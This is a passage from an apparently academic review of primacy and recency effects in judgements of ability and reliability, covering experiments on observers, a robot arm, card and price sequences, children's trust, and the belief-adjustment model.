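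If they are right, looking more closely may not protect an observer from primacy. Someone who gets several pieces of information from each answer may feel well informed after only a few answers, and so stop revising their impression sooner. This differs from inattention caused by boredom, which closer observation ought to reduce.

### Three explanations

Psychologists have offered many explanations of primacy, but only three could apply to successes and failures. One that doesn't apply is that people who hear a list of adjectives might reasonably assume that the speaker put the most important ones first. A person answering test questions does not choose which ones to get right first. Even for adjectives, Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested this explanation with descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious" and found no evidence for it.

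In *reinterpretation*, Asch's explanation of primacy with adjectives, observers interpret later information to fit their first impression. With successes and failures, they might misremember a late failure as a success, or recall a poor second half as a good one. Allen and Feldman favoured an explanation of this kind.

Anderson and Hubert (1963) attributed primacy to *fading attention*. On this account, observers take in less and less as the sequence continues because they are tired or bored, or have already made up their minds.

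With *discounting*, observers notice the late outcomes and remember them correctly, but don't treat them as evidence of ability. They decide that the person who started well has become careless, or that the person who started badly has made some lucky guesses. Jones and colleagues preferred this account.

These explanations differ in how many successes an observer should remember. Suppose one person solves 10 of the first 15 problems and 5 of the last 15, and another does the reverse. An observer who stops watching halfway and assumes that the rest went the same way will remember 20 successes for the first person and 10 for the second. An observer who watches everything but misremembers a fifth of the late outcomes that clash with the first half will remember 17 and 13. An observer who only discounts the later outcomes will correctly remember 15 for both, but will rate their ability mainly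 on the first half.

The explanations also make different predictions for when observers must attend to every outcome, and for when the items are plain numbers, which have no hidden meaning or disputable cause.

| Explanation | Recalled score | If observers attend to every item | If the items are plain numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Biased towards the early outcomes | Primacy remains | No primacy |
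| Fading attention | Biased towards the early outcomes | No primacy | Primacy remains |
| Discounting | Accurate | Primacy remains | No primacy |

### What the recalled scores can settle

The recalled scores are hard to reconcile with discounting, the explanation that Jones and colleagues preferred. If observers had registered every late failure and merely blamed it on poor motivation, they should have remembered the same total in every order. Instead, their recalled totals varied with the order, as did those of McAndrew's participants. Allen and Feldman's tutors also misdescribed the second half of the session, which discounting alone would not explain.

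However, a recalled score depends on more than memory. Few people keep an exact count over 30 problems, so most have to estimate the total when asked. An observer who has already decided that the person is clever may reason that a clever person probably got about 18. In that case, the observer discounted the late failures and formed a high opinion of the person's ability, and that opinion biased the recalled score rather than resulting from it.

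A better test would ask about outcomes one at a time. *Affect and Memory*, a dissertation on how position in a list affects liking and recall, notes that several studies of trait words found primacy in people's impressions but recency in what they could recall. Dreben and colleagues found a similar mismatch. These people had clearly taken in the late items, which counts against the simplest form of fading attention, in which observers miss those items altogether. It doesn't rule out that observers notice the late items without bothering to revise their impression, since people can often repeat the last few words they heard without having thought about them.

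Hartwick's experiment, in which people read about a literature student, suggests two separate processes. Memory errors were associated with ratings of the student's performance and effort, but ratings of ability showed primacy only when readers had been thinking about ability.

The effort ratings raise a problem for discounting that doesn't depend on memory. If readers who saw the student's good work first blamed the later bad work on laziness, and readers who saw the bad work first attributed the later good work to trying hard, the first group should have rated the student's effort lower. Hartwick instead found primacy in effort, with the student seeming to have tried harder when the good work came first. Readers may have attributed the later work to luck or the difficulty of the assignments, but they don't appear to have attributed it to motivation.

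### Expecting a memory test

The strongest support for fading attention comes from experiments that gave people a reason to keep paying attention. Anderson and Hubert told some participants to expect a test on all the adjectives describing a person. According to Smith, this eliminated the primacy effect or turned it into a recency effect. The instruction gave participants a reason to listen to the end but didn't change the adjectives, so they could still have reinterpreted or discounted the later ones.

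Curley and colleagues (1988) found a similar effect with medical evidence. Medical and nursing students watched 28 slides about a symptom and a disease, then estimated how strongly the two were related. The earlier slides influenced their estimates more. When the students knew in advance that they would have to recall the evidence, the primacy effect shrank.

Smith groups these results with an experiment by Lichtenstein and Srull (1987), which may have a different explanation. Participants read statements about a person's behaviour, with most of the favourable ones either early or late. Half recalled the statements before rating how likeable the person was, and half gave their rating first. Smith reports primacy when people did not need to recall anything and recency when they did. But the recall came after the last statement, so the order of the two tasks can't have changed how closely anyone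 read the statements. It more likely changed what they based the rating on. People who have just listed what they remember may judge from that list, in which the latest statements are likely to be prominent.

This could also explain why expecting a memory test sometimes produces recency instead of just removing primacy. If fading attention were the only cause of order effects, people who attended equally to every item should weight every item equally. Recency suggests that late information has some advantage of its own, such as being fresher in memory, which poor attention normally hides.

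Numbers provide a cleaner test because people don't have to interpret them as evidence about someone's character. In the two experiments of *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average after the last one. They gave much more weight to the earlier numbers. Neither reinterpretation nor discounting can easily explain this. People may have paid less attention to the later numbers, or they may have settled on a rough average early and then adjusted it too little.

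McAndrew's experiment is evidence against the fading-attention explanation. Participants marked every answer themselves, so they must have attended to even the thirtieth answer at least long enough to decide whether it was right, yet they still showed primacy. Fading attention fits this result only in the weaker form that Newtson and Rindner proposed, in which observers register each outcome but stop using it to revise their opinion. That version is hard to distinguish from discounting, except that it doesn't require observers to have a reason for ignoring the late outcomes.

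Evidence about tired or unmotivated observers is also mixed. *Heels over head?*, Ehrenberg and Alpuim's guide to order effects for journalists, states that primacy is stronger when people are tired, distracted or not very motivated to be accurate. This is what we would expect if fading attention causes primacy. But when Smith's frisbee players gave final judgements, only those with a high motivation to think showed primacy. People who enjoy thinking may form a detailed impression early and defend it better, but a single experiment is weak evidence for this.

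Experiments in which observers failed to connect the two halves of a description give reinterpretation some indirect support. Luchins, whose work Nykon discusses, described someone called Jim as introverted in one passage and extraverted in another. When participants did an unrelated task between the passages, recency replaced primacy, but many of them said that the passages must be about two different people. Those who read both passages without a break had little trouble seeing Jim as one person. Nykon infers that recency may have appeared only because readers no longer thought of Jim as one person. People can't reinterpret new information to fit an old impression unless they think both concern the same person. A mix of successes and failures is less likely to suggest two different people, because the same student can easily get some answers right and others wrong.

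No single explanation fits all of these results. Fading attention probably accounts for much of the primacy with adjectives and numbers, where it is a simple explanation and a warning about a memory test weakens the effect. It is less convincing for ability, because McAndrew's participants attended to every answer and Hartwick's showed primacy in ability only when they were thinking about ability. Those results suggest that observers also do something specific to judging ability, such as settling early on a level and treating it as fixed. An experiment could help to separate these possibilities by telling observers in advance that they would have to report the score for each half. If they reported both scores correctly and still rated the person whose successes came early as more intelligent, discounting would be the better explanation.

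### Limits of the evidence

The original findings agree well, but they come from similar experiments. The observers were mostly students in fairly small groups, and researchers at the time did not preregister their analyses. Smith's review gives the direction of the effects and often their statistical significance, but not their size, so a reader cannot tell from it whether an early run of successes raised ratings by one point or five.

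Nearly all of the tasks also consisted of separate questions, where getting one right gave little help with the next. Jones and Welsh argued in 1971 that this made learning seem unlikely, and they found recency when the task was a game of strategy. An observer who believes that the person cannot be learning has less reason to treat a late improvement as real and may be quicker to dismiss late outcomes as luck, but still has no reason to give the early outcomes more weight.

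Participants also gave a final judgement in every ability study where Smith's review found primacy, so Smith considered it premature to call the effect robust. The closest modern experiments, which used footage of football and frisbee players, found primacy in final judgements too. But final judgements do not always show primacy: Rottman and Zhang found no significant order effect when people judged a drug after 24 episodes in one sitting.

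Averages may also hide differences between observers. Nykon asked 244 women to describe themselves, then selected 73 who consistently described themselves as strongly introverted or extraverted and 59 who did neither. These women then listened to taped descriptions of three people and predicted how each would behave. Only the women without a strong view of themselves as introverted or extraverted were influenced more by the first information than by later information. This experiment concerned personality, but something similar could be true of ability. A chess player, for example, might judge another player's record differently from someone who has never thought much about chess.

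Beliefs about ability seem to matter too. Butler, in *Making judgments about ability* (2000), studied 613 adolescents and 42 teachers. Those who thought ability was fixed found a person's initial result more informative. According to Smith's summary, they inferred higher ability from declining scores, while people who thought ability could grow inferred it from rising ones. This supports the idea that observers discount late outcomes when they don't believe the person's ability could have changed. The same records could therefore produce primacy in one classroom and recency in another.

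People who appraise performance outside the laboratory may also have reasons to reward improvement. *Do Trends Matter?* (Schmidt, 2017) found that university athletes whose performance was improving received higher appraisals, the pattern Jones and colleagues had originally expected.

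## Recency in judgements of accuracy and competence

In most of the experiments that found primacy, participants judged how able a person was. In several recent experiments, participants judged how well a machine worked, whether a source was right, or which of two possibilities a series of clues supported. Most of these experiments found recency or no order effect.

### A robot that failed late

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a small flat-pack table. The arm delivered all the parts in two videos, only some in two, and none in two. One group saw the robot improve, starting with the two failures, and another saw it get worse, ending with them. A third group saw a success first and last, with both failures in the middle.

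After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had performed in that video. After the sixth, they played a short memory game and then answered a longer questionnaire about the robot as a whole. The researchers recruited 54 people online, 18 for each group, and dropped one who failed the attention checks.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Improving record | Failures in the middle | Worsening record |
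|---|---|---|---|
| Competence in each video, averaged | 3.46 | 3.73 | 3.61 |
| Competence overall, one similar question at the end | 3.44 | 3.56 | 2.18 |
| Competence overall, seven questions at the end | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.01 |
| Trust, four questions at the end | 3.68 | 3.65 | 2.59 |

The averages in the first row do not differ significantly, so the people who saw the worsening record had not found the individual videos any worse. But on all three final measures they rated the robot significantly lower than either other group did. Since the improving record is the worsening one in reverse order, this is a recency effect.

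To test for primacy, the researchers compared the improving record with the one that had its failures in the middle. Both ended with a success, but only the improving record began with a failure. If a bad first impression lasts, the improving record should have received lower ratings. The ratings were almost identical, and Luebbers and colleagues called the result inconclusive.

They were right not to treat it as evidence against primacy. Suppose an observer's rating is a weighted average of the six videos, with a success scored as 1, a partial success as 0.5 and a failure as 0. The table shows how three such observers would rate the records.

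| Weights, from first video to last | Improving record | Failures in the middle | Worsening record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Each weight 0.8 times the next | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The first observer gives extra weight only to the last video. The second also gives the first video more weight than any of the next three, but rates the improving record and the one with failures in the middle equally, so the experiment would not have revealed that extra weight. The third observer uses geometric discounting and should rate the record with failures in the middle between the other two. That rating would be about 2.5 on the seven-question competence scale, rather than the actual 2.88. With 18 people in a group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The peak-end rule would also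 fit the ratings, because all three records had equally bad worst moments and only the worsening one ended badly.

Late successes did not seem to help the robot as much as late failures hurt it. If the weights depended only on position, the improving record should have gained about as much as the worsening record lost. But on the similar question asked at the end, the worsening record lost 1.4 points compared with the average for the individual videos, while the improving record gained nothing. Garnefeld and Steinhoff, cited by Luebbers and colleagues, found recency for bad experiences but primacy for good ones when people read day-by-day descriptions of hotel stays. Something similar may have happened with the robot. Alternatively, people may judge a robot more harshly as a whole than one video at a time. A general drop of 0.7 points, combined with a recency effect of 0.7 points in each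 direction, would produce almost the same figures.

Some of the lost trust is easy to defend, since one of the trust questions was about the robot's future tasks. But most of the competence questions were about the past, including whether the robot had regularly failed to complete its tasks, and the robot had failed equally often in every order.

### Two kinds of judge

Because each participant in the robot experiment saw only one order, the results cannot show whether order affected most people slightly or a few people strongly. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had each person judge the same evidence in several orders. A wheel spin determined which of two decks was used, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants drew four cards from that deck, returning each before drawing the next. After every card, they reported how likely each deck was to be the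 one in use, and they earned more for accurate reports. Each deck's main colour made up 60% of its cards in one version and 80% in another.

Sarnoff compares this to a manager judging from a series of tasks whether a worker's ability is high or low, with a blue card as a success and an orange card as a failure. Unlike a worker, the deck could not improve or get tired, and participants knew how the draws worked. The outcomes were therefore exchangeable, so any order effect was a mistake.

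With the 60% decks, someone who sees three blue cards and one orange card should be 69% confident that the deck is the blue one. Participants reported 72% on average when the orange card came second, 73% when it came third and 62% when it came last. These averages suggest that people generally give the last card somewhat too much weight.

Few people behaved like the average. Sarnoff used a statistical model to divide the participants into two groups. The larger group, 33 of the 47 people, showed no significant order effect. The other 14 reported probabilities 38 percentage points lower when the orange card came last, and many thought the orange deck was more likely, even though three of their four cards were blue. With the 80% decks, 11 of 48 people were in the smaller group, and their reports were 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last. With the 60% decks, the corresponding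 drop after only three cards was 25 points.

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because Sarnoff used the same reports to form the groups and to compare them. However, people who overreacted to a conflicting third card in one sequence also tended to overreact to a conflicting fourth card in another. The correlation was 0.72, which would be surprising if the large drops were occasional slips.

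A group average can therefore combine two kinds of judge. If managers behave like Sarnoff's participants, a worker who fails at the last task will usually be judged no more harshly for the timing, but occasionally much more harshly. The robot ratings may be split in a similar way. The robot's average competence rating was 0.9 points lower for the worsening record than for the improving one. Everyone may have marked it down by about one point, or half may have marked it down by nearly two and the rest not at all.

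Sarnoff found no sign of primacy. With three cards, it made almost no difference whether the orange card came first or second. The overreaction to a late conflicting card disappeared quickly. People in the smaller group lowered their estimates sharply when the third card was orange, but after a blue fourth card, their estimates were about the same as if the orange card had come second.

The larger group ignored order, but its beliefs were still inaccurate. One orange card cancels one blue card, so three blue cards and one orange card provide the same evidence as two blue cards. Yet with the 60% decks, these participants were about 7 points more confident after the four cards than after the two. They seem to have treated a longer record as stronger evidence even when the additional cards cancelled out.

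### A failure after a run of successes

Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021), in *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?*, found a similar overreaction and showed that it depends on a streak. Participants saw an asset's price change six times, then judged whether the asset was good or bad. A good asset's price rose 70% of the time and a bad asset's price fell 70% of the time, and participants knew that an asset's quality never changed. Five of the six changes went in one direction and one in the other. The four experiments had 1,482 participants, excluding people whose beliefs were too far from the correct ones.

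A rise and a fall are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so a fall should undo the effect of the rise before it. For good assets in the main experiment, the correct change in belief was about 7.7 percentage points each way. Participants became only 3.0 points more confident that the asset was good after the last rise before the fall, but 13.7 points less confident after the fall. For bad assets, the corresponding changes were 6.0 and 14.3 points.

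As with Sarnoff's cards, most of the overreaction did not last. When another rise followed the fall, participants recovered about 12 of the nearly 16 points they had just lost. Participants overreacted to the odd change only when at least two changes in the same direction came before it. When the odd change came first or second, their reactions were about right for bad assets and too weak for good ones.

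If people judge agents in the same way, a fourth success in a row will barely raise their opinion of an agent, but a failure after it will lower that opinion a lot. Experimenters will therefore find a large recency effect if the record ends with that failure, but a small one if it ends with another success. If the agent keeps failing instead, the failures become a new streak, and each further failure should affect people's opinion less than is justified.

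This makes it unlikely that broken streaks explain the whole recency effect in the robot experiment. The worsening record went gradually from two successes through two partial successes to two failures. The last video showed the second failure in a row, so it should have been less surprising than the first.

Kieren and colleagues also examined how share prices reacted when more than 1,400 US firms announced their earnings between 2009 and 2020. Prices reacted more strongly to an unexpectedly good or bad result when the previous result had been a surprise in the opposite direction. This suggests that the effect also occurs outside simple experiments, although part of the stronger reaction may have been justified because a firm's prospects can change.

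### Children and an informant who makes one mistake

Psychologists who study how children learn from other people have asked whether an informant's early mistake reduces their trust more than a late one. In *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant’s ongoing accuracy*, Ronfard and Lane (2016) had 120 children aged 4 to 7 play four rounds of a game. In each round, a woman in a video looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child chose a cup and then saw where the sticker was. The woman was wrong once, in the first, second or third round, and right in the other three.

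The children's choices mostly followed the beta formula for combining successes and failures. After one mistake and no correct answers, the formula puts the woman's chance of being right at 0.33, and most children chose the other cup. After one correct answer and one mistake, it gives 0.50, and about half of them followed her. After two correct answers and one mistake, it gives 0.60, and they followed her well over half the time. The main exception was the first round, where the formula starts at 0.50 but most of the children already believed her.

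By the fourth round, every child had seen the woman give two correct answers and make one mistake, and the groups differed only in when the mistake had happened. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed her. When Ronfard and Lane adjusted for age, sex and the children's impressions of her, among other things, children were more likely to follow her if her mistake had come in the third round than in the second, which is the opposite of a recency effect. But children who saw the mistake in the first round did not differ significantly from those who saw it in the third, and Ronfard and Lane concluded that there was no robust effect in either direction.

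The children also rated how nice and how smart the woman was. These ratings fell by about a tenth of the scale immediately after the mistake, but they had recovered by the end of the game. The mistake's effect was also temporary with the cards and prices.

This result is limited evidence against order effects. Each group had about 40 children, and each child made only one choice in the fourth round, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A single mistake in four rounds is also a very small change in accuracy. Ronfard and Lane wondered whether trust would recover if the woman had been wrong several times in a row.

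A judge can ignore order without carefully counting successes and failures. Pasquini et al. (2007) showed children two informants who named familiar objects, one more accurately than the other. Four-year-olds trusted the more accurate one even when she was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only if one informant had made no mistakes, which suggests that they mistrusted anyone who made a single error. Such a child would show no order effect, because one mistake, early or late, would be enough to lose their trust.

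Other experiments have tested children with one informant who is always wrong about where something is hidden. *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (Ronfard and Lane, 2019) describes how 3-year-olds typically go on believing the informant, while 4- and 5-year-olds soon learn to look in the other place. Most of the children in the sticker game were old enough to learn from a mistake, so younger children might have behaved differently.

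The woman in the sticker game was also a stranger, whereas children usually know the people they learn from. In *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), children aged 3 to 5 initially trusted a familiar teacher more than an unfamiliar one. If a child already knows the person, a mistake that comes first in an experiment may therefore come late in the child's experience of that person.

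### Late sources and late outcomes

Recency can also affect how people combine several sources. Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, showed adults a sequence of six predictions about whether the correct colour was red or blue. Each came from a source with a stated reliability, such as 65%. Participants then chose a colour. Some experiments included sources that were right less than half the time. A prediction of red from a 35% source is evidence for blue, exactly as strong as a prediction of blue from a 65% source.

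The researchers estimated how much each position in the sequence influenced the choices. Across their first three experiments, the first source had 27.5% less weight than the last on average, and in the two later experiments it had 21.1% less. The gap ranged from 11% to 40% in the individual experiments, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In two of the five experiments, letting the weights vary by position did not clearly improve the model's predictions.

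The experiment shows recency across sources, in that people may give too much weight to whoever speaks last. It can't show whether they would think better of a source that had recently been right, because participants learned each source's reliability from a label and never saw a source succeed early and fail late, or the reverse.

The two effects could work against each other. Suppose a manager thinks highly of an adviser because the adviser's first few forecasts were right. If that adviser speaks first at a meeting, the manager may still give their advice less weight than a later speaker's. An observer could not tell from the decision alone that the manager's opinion of the adviser showed primacy.

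Telling participants how reliable a source was did not ensure that they used the information correctly either. A source that is right half the time gives no information about which of two colours is correct, but participants treated the 50% sources as if they were right between 54% and 62% of the time. If people can't fully ignore a source labelled as useless, they may also find it hard to ignore one they have to judge from its record.

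### Memory, surprise and change

Late outcomes might have more influence because they are fresher in memory, because people have forgotten the early ones, because a late contradiction surprises people, or because the agent seems to have changed. More than one of these explanations may apply in the same experiment.

If late outcomes have more influence only because they are fresh in memory, a distraction before the final judgement should reduce the recency effect. It did in the simulated shopping trips of Sörqvist and colleagues. In the robot experiment, participants played a memory game before the final questions, but their ratings still showed strong recency. The game may have been too brief to distract them enough, but freshness alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of more than a point.

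Forgetting should matter more when a record is long or people have a lot to keep track of, which would fit Rottman and Zhang's finding of recency over 24 days but not in a single sitting. Kieren, Mertes and Weber (2024), in *Information Partitioning, Learning, and Beliefs*, gave people the same information either in many small pieces or in fewer large ones. With the small pieces, people remembered the information less well and overreacted to the latest signals. Similarly, Ota and colleagues found that people gave early sources less weight when every informative source was wrong more often than right. Having to reverse each prediction may have made it harder to remember the earlier ones.

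Forgetting can't easily explain the results with cards and prices, because the earlier outcomes stayed on the screen. Surprise explains them better. Sarnoff also gave participants a starting probability and asked how a single card would change it. The people who had overreacted to an orange card after three blue ones reacted much less when they started from about the same probability but had not drawn the three blue cards themselves, and their final estimates were 19 points higher. They overreacted to conflicting evidence only when it interrupted a sequence they had watched.

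Kieren and colleagues found that participants took longer to respond to a price change that broke a streak than to one that continued it. As a streak grew, they responded faster to changes that continued it and more slowly to the change that broke it. The researchers suggest that people become less attentive once their beliefs seem good enough, then focus so much on a contradiction that they overestimate its importance. On this account, the loss of attention that could produce primacy may lead to recency if the record ends with a surprise.

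Recency would be reasonable if participants believed that the agent had changed, but this does not explain the recency found with cards and prices, because participants knew that the deck or asset stayed the same. Kieren and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which participants could see the future prices, so they had no need to guess whether a trend would continue. These participants still overreacted when a streak ended.

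This explanation is more plausible for people and machines. In the six experiments of *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, participants saw eight outcomes and then predicted the next one. The outcomes came from a mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. The longer the final streak, the more strongly participants expected it to continue. This is sensible if the person or market may have changed, or if the success rate is unknown.

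People's ratings of the robot's competence fell almost as much as their trust in it. If they had lowered their opinion only because they thought the robot had broken down, they should have trusted it less in future without thinking it had been less competent in the past. Some of them may have taken the competence questions to be about how good the robot was by the end. Otherwise, the late failures must also have distorted their view of its earlier performance.

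## A single final judgement or a rating after each outcome

In the ability experiments that found primacy, observers gave one rating after the last problem. Sarnoff's participants, some of whom overreacted to a late card, gave a new estimate after every card. Hogarth and Einhorn argued in *Order effects in belief updating* (1992) that this difference in procedure explains much of the conflict between studies of order effects. In their *belief-adjustment model*, which Smith describes and tests, an observer starts from an existing opinion, the *anchor*, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Observers should show recency if they adjust it after every outcome and primacy if they adjust it only once, at the end.

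### Adjusting after every outcome

The basic equation is

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*].

*S*ₖ is the observer's opinion after *k* outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S*ₖ₋₁ is the anchor, the opinion just before the latest outcome. *s*(*x*ₖ) is how good or bad the latest outcome seems to the observer, *R* is the reference point it is compared with, and *w*ₖ is the weight of the adjustment. If the question is whether an agent is reliable, each outcome counts either for or against, so a success can score +1 and a failure −1, with *R* = 0.

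The weight depends on the anchor. After a failure it is α*S*ₖ₋₁, and after a success it is β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁), where α and β are the observer's sensitivities to bad and good news. The same failure therefore does more damage to a high opinion than to a low one, a prediction that Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues examine in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. Take an observer who starts at 0.5 and has a sensitivity of 0.5 to both kinds of news:

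| | Success, then failure | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first outcome | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| After the second outcome | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 |

In both orders, the first outcome moves the opinion by 0.25 and the second moves it by 0.375, so the observer ends up preferring the agent that succeeded last. For one success and one failure, the gap between the final opinions in the two orders is always α × β, the product of the two sensitivities, whatever the starting opinion. An observer with a sensitivity of 0.8 to failures and 0.2 to successes would show a smaller order effect, 0.16 instead of 0.25, despite reacting strongly to failures.

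When the two sensitivities are equal, each outcome moves the opinion a fixed fraction of the way to 1 or 0, which is geometric discounting in another form. With a sensitivity of 0.1, ten successes followed by ten failures leave the opinion at 0.29, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.71. These values are close to the estimates of 0.30 and 0.70 that a discounting factor of 0.9 gave earlier. Hogarth and Einhorn, however, propose the rule to describe what people do, whether or not the agent changes.

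The recency effect requires both successes and failures. If every outcome is good, each one multiplies the distance between the opinion and 1 by some fraction, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. *Information sequence, response mode and asset valuation judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model as predicting strong recency for mixed information and no order effect for consistent information. Much of the evidence comes from accounting, and the review *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) calls the model integral to research there on how people revise beliefs. Smith reports that Ashton and Ashton gave accountants and auditing students four pieces of evidence, and that their running judgements showed recency when the evidence was mixed but no order effect when it was all positive or all negative.

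*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993) partly contradicts this. It also found recency with mixed evidence, even after people were trained to understand the task and assess the evidence. But when the same people judged several sequences, the size of the effect depended mainly on how far apart the two pieces of evidence were in value, whether or not they pointed in the same direction. An excellent performance followed by an adequate one might therefore leave a lower opinion than the reverse order, although both performances count as successes.

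In a second version of Hogarth and Einhorn's model, an adequate performance lowers a very high opinion. This version covers estimates, such as how skilled a player is, and sets *R* at the observer's current opinion instead of at zero. The observer's opinion then moves part of the way towards the level of the latest performance. It is hard to know in advance which version applies. "Is this player good enough for the team?" sounds like a yes-or-no evaluation and "How good is this player?" sounds like an estimate, but an observer could easily treat them as the same question.

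Sarnoff's cards pose a different problem for the weights. In the model, the effect of the next outcome depends on the observer's current opinion but not on how they formed it. But people overreacted much less to an orange card when they had not drawn the blue cards themselves, so a high opinion alone doesn't seem to cause the overreaction.

### Adjusting once, at the end

For a final judgement, the model assumes that the observer combines the evidence into one overall impression and adjusts the anchor once. If the observer had no opinion beforehand, the first outcome becomes the anchor. With a success scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the version of the model for estimates gives

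judgement = first outcome + *w* × (average of the other outcomes − first outcome).

Suppose *w* is 0.5. For three successes followed by three failures, the anchor is 1 and the other five outcomes average 0.4, so the judgement is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. For the reverse order, the anchor is 0 and the other five average 0.6, so the judgement is 0.30. The first outcome has half the total weight, and the other five have a tenth each.

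To weight all six outcomes equally, the observer would have to move five-sixths of the way from the anchor to the average of the other five. Any smaller adjustment gives a primacy effect. With twenty outcomes, the correct adjustment is nineteen-twentieths, and an observer who still moved only halfway would give the first outcome nineteen times as much weight as any other.

On this explanation, primacy can occur even when observers take in every outcome and weight all the later ones equally. They don't have to stop paying attention, misremember late failures or blame them on bad luck. The explanation could therefore apply to McAndrew's participants, who marked all thirty answers and still rated the student with early successes as more intelligent.

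The model also makes two predictions that can't be tested by comparing a worsening record with its mirror image. One is that only the first outcome has extra influence. With *w* at 0.5, a record of one success, three failures and two more successes should be rated 0.70, the same as three successes followed by three failures. If observers rate it lower, the other early outcomes must have extra influence too. The other prediction is that a final judgement of a familiar agent should show no order effect, because the observer's previous opinion is the anchor and all the new outcomes enter together in a single adjustment. In the ability experiments, observers usually judged strangers, for whom the model predicts the most primacy.

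### The review of 76 experiments

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish between the judgement an experimenter asks for and the way people process the evidence. People who give a running judgement must update after every outcome, but those who give only a final judgement may update along the way or wait until the end. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update along the way when the evidence was complex, meaning that each item was unfamiliar or contained a lot of information, because it is hard to keep a lot of information in mind for a single adjustment.

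They also expected long sequences to push judgements towards primacy. Each new item makes up a smaller share of the evidence seen so far, so opinions should become less sensitive to new items, and people may also get tired. They classed sequences of 2 to 12 items as short and those of 17 or more as long.

The table compares the predictions for mixed evidence with the results of the 76 experiments reviewed. The three numbers are how many experiments found primacy, recency and no order effect, in that order.

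| Sequence | Final judgement: prediction | Final judgement: results | Running judgement: prediction | Running judgement: results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple | Primacy | 19, 5, 3 | Recency | 0, 16, 0 |
| Short, complex | Recency | 1, 7, 1 | Recency | 0, 2, 0 |
| Long, simple | Shift towards primacy | 12, 2, 0 | Shift towards primacy | 2, 0, 0 |
| Long, complex | Shift towards primacy | 2, 1, 1 | Shift towards primacy | 0, 2, 0 |
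| All | | 34, 15, 5 | | 2, 20, 0 |

When people gave a rating after each outcome, recency appeared in 20 of 22 experiments, and both exceptions used long, simple sequences. Results were much less consistent when people gave a single final judgement, where primacy appeared in 34 of 54 experiments. Across all 76 experiments, primacy appeared in 36 and recency in 35, so a reviewer who ignored the type of judgement could have concluded that order effects were unpredictable.

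Hogarth and Einhorn developed the model to explain results of this kind, so these counts do not test it independently. The experiments also differed in much more than when people gave their judgements, since some studied jurors, others auditors, and others people reading adjectives. The counts do not reflect how large or certain each result was.

Experiments that change only the type of judgement are more convincing. In a 1965 experiment that Smith describes, Stewart found primacy when people rated someone once after reading a list of adjectives, and recency when they rated the person after each adjective. Kerstholt and Jackson found the same difference in 1998 when people judged whether a defendant was guilty, either after all the witness statements or after each one. Dreben and colleagues also found this pattern, though the primacy in their final judgements was slight.

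Research on causal learning supports the claim about recency more than the claim about primacy. People watch a possible cause and its effect occur together or separately over many trials, and judge how strongly they are related. Collins and Shanks (2002), in *Momentary and integrative response strategies in causal judgment*, found recency when people gave a judgement after every ten trials. When people gave only one judgement at the end, primacy appeared in one experiment and no order effect appeared in two. Glautier (2008), in *Memory & Cognition*, also found that asking for judgements along the way could turn primacy into strong recency.

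Asking repeatedly might change what people believe, or only how they understand the question. Rottman and Zhang list several possible explanations. Frequent questions could keep people's attention from fading, or could use up the working memory they need to hold on to an early hypothesis. People might also assume that each question is about the period since the last one, as someone who rated an employee in January may reasonably assume that a February rating covers only February. They could then give a low rating after a run of late failures while still remembering the early successes.

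Hogarth and Einhorn's own experiments used four scenarios, one of them about a baseball player whose form improved sharply after coaching. When the evidence was mixed, they found recency in both final and running judgements. Smith considers this fully consistent with the model. But the model predicts primacy in final judgements of short, simple evidence, so the final judgements fit only if the scenarios were complex enough to make people update as they went. A player who improves after coaching also gives observers a good reason to trust the later results.

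### Footballers and frisbee players

Greenlees and colleagues (2007) were the first to test the model on sporting ability. Soccer coaches, players and people who didn't play watched eight clips of a player receiving a pass, turning past an opponent and passing to a teammate. The clips ran from successful to unsuccessful or the other way round. Half of the observers rated the player only at the end, and the other half rated the player after each clip as well as at the end.

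The player with the worsening record got higher ratings for ability in both groups. Experience made no difference either, although the model implies that non-players should find the clips unfamiliar, update as they go and show recency. Greenlees and colleagues suggested that observers might have divided each clip into three parts, which would turn a short sequence into a long one of 24 items. Smith's simpler objection was that observers in the running group might not have reconsidered their opinion very thoroughly along the way, because they gave only one overall rating after each clip and rated the player on all five criteria only at the end.

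Smith tested this with 240 club players of ultimate frisbee, a team sport played with a flying disc, and published the results with Greenlees and Manley in 2009. Observers first watched the same clips of a control player. They then watched the target player catch and throw the disc eight times, with three good attempts followed by two moderate ones and three poor ones, or in the reverse order. One group gave a single set of ratings at the end. A second gave a brief rating of overall ability after each clip, as in the football experiment. A third gave all five ratings after each clip, which took about 12 seconds. A fourth gave ratings only at the end but had a 12-second gap after each clip, in case the pauses alone affected judgement.

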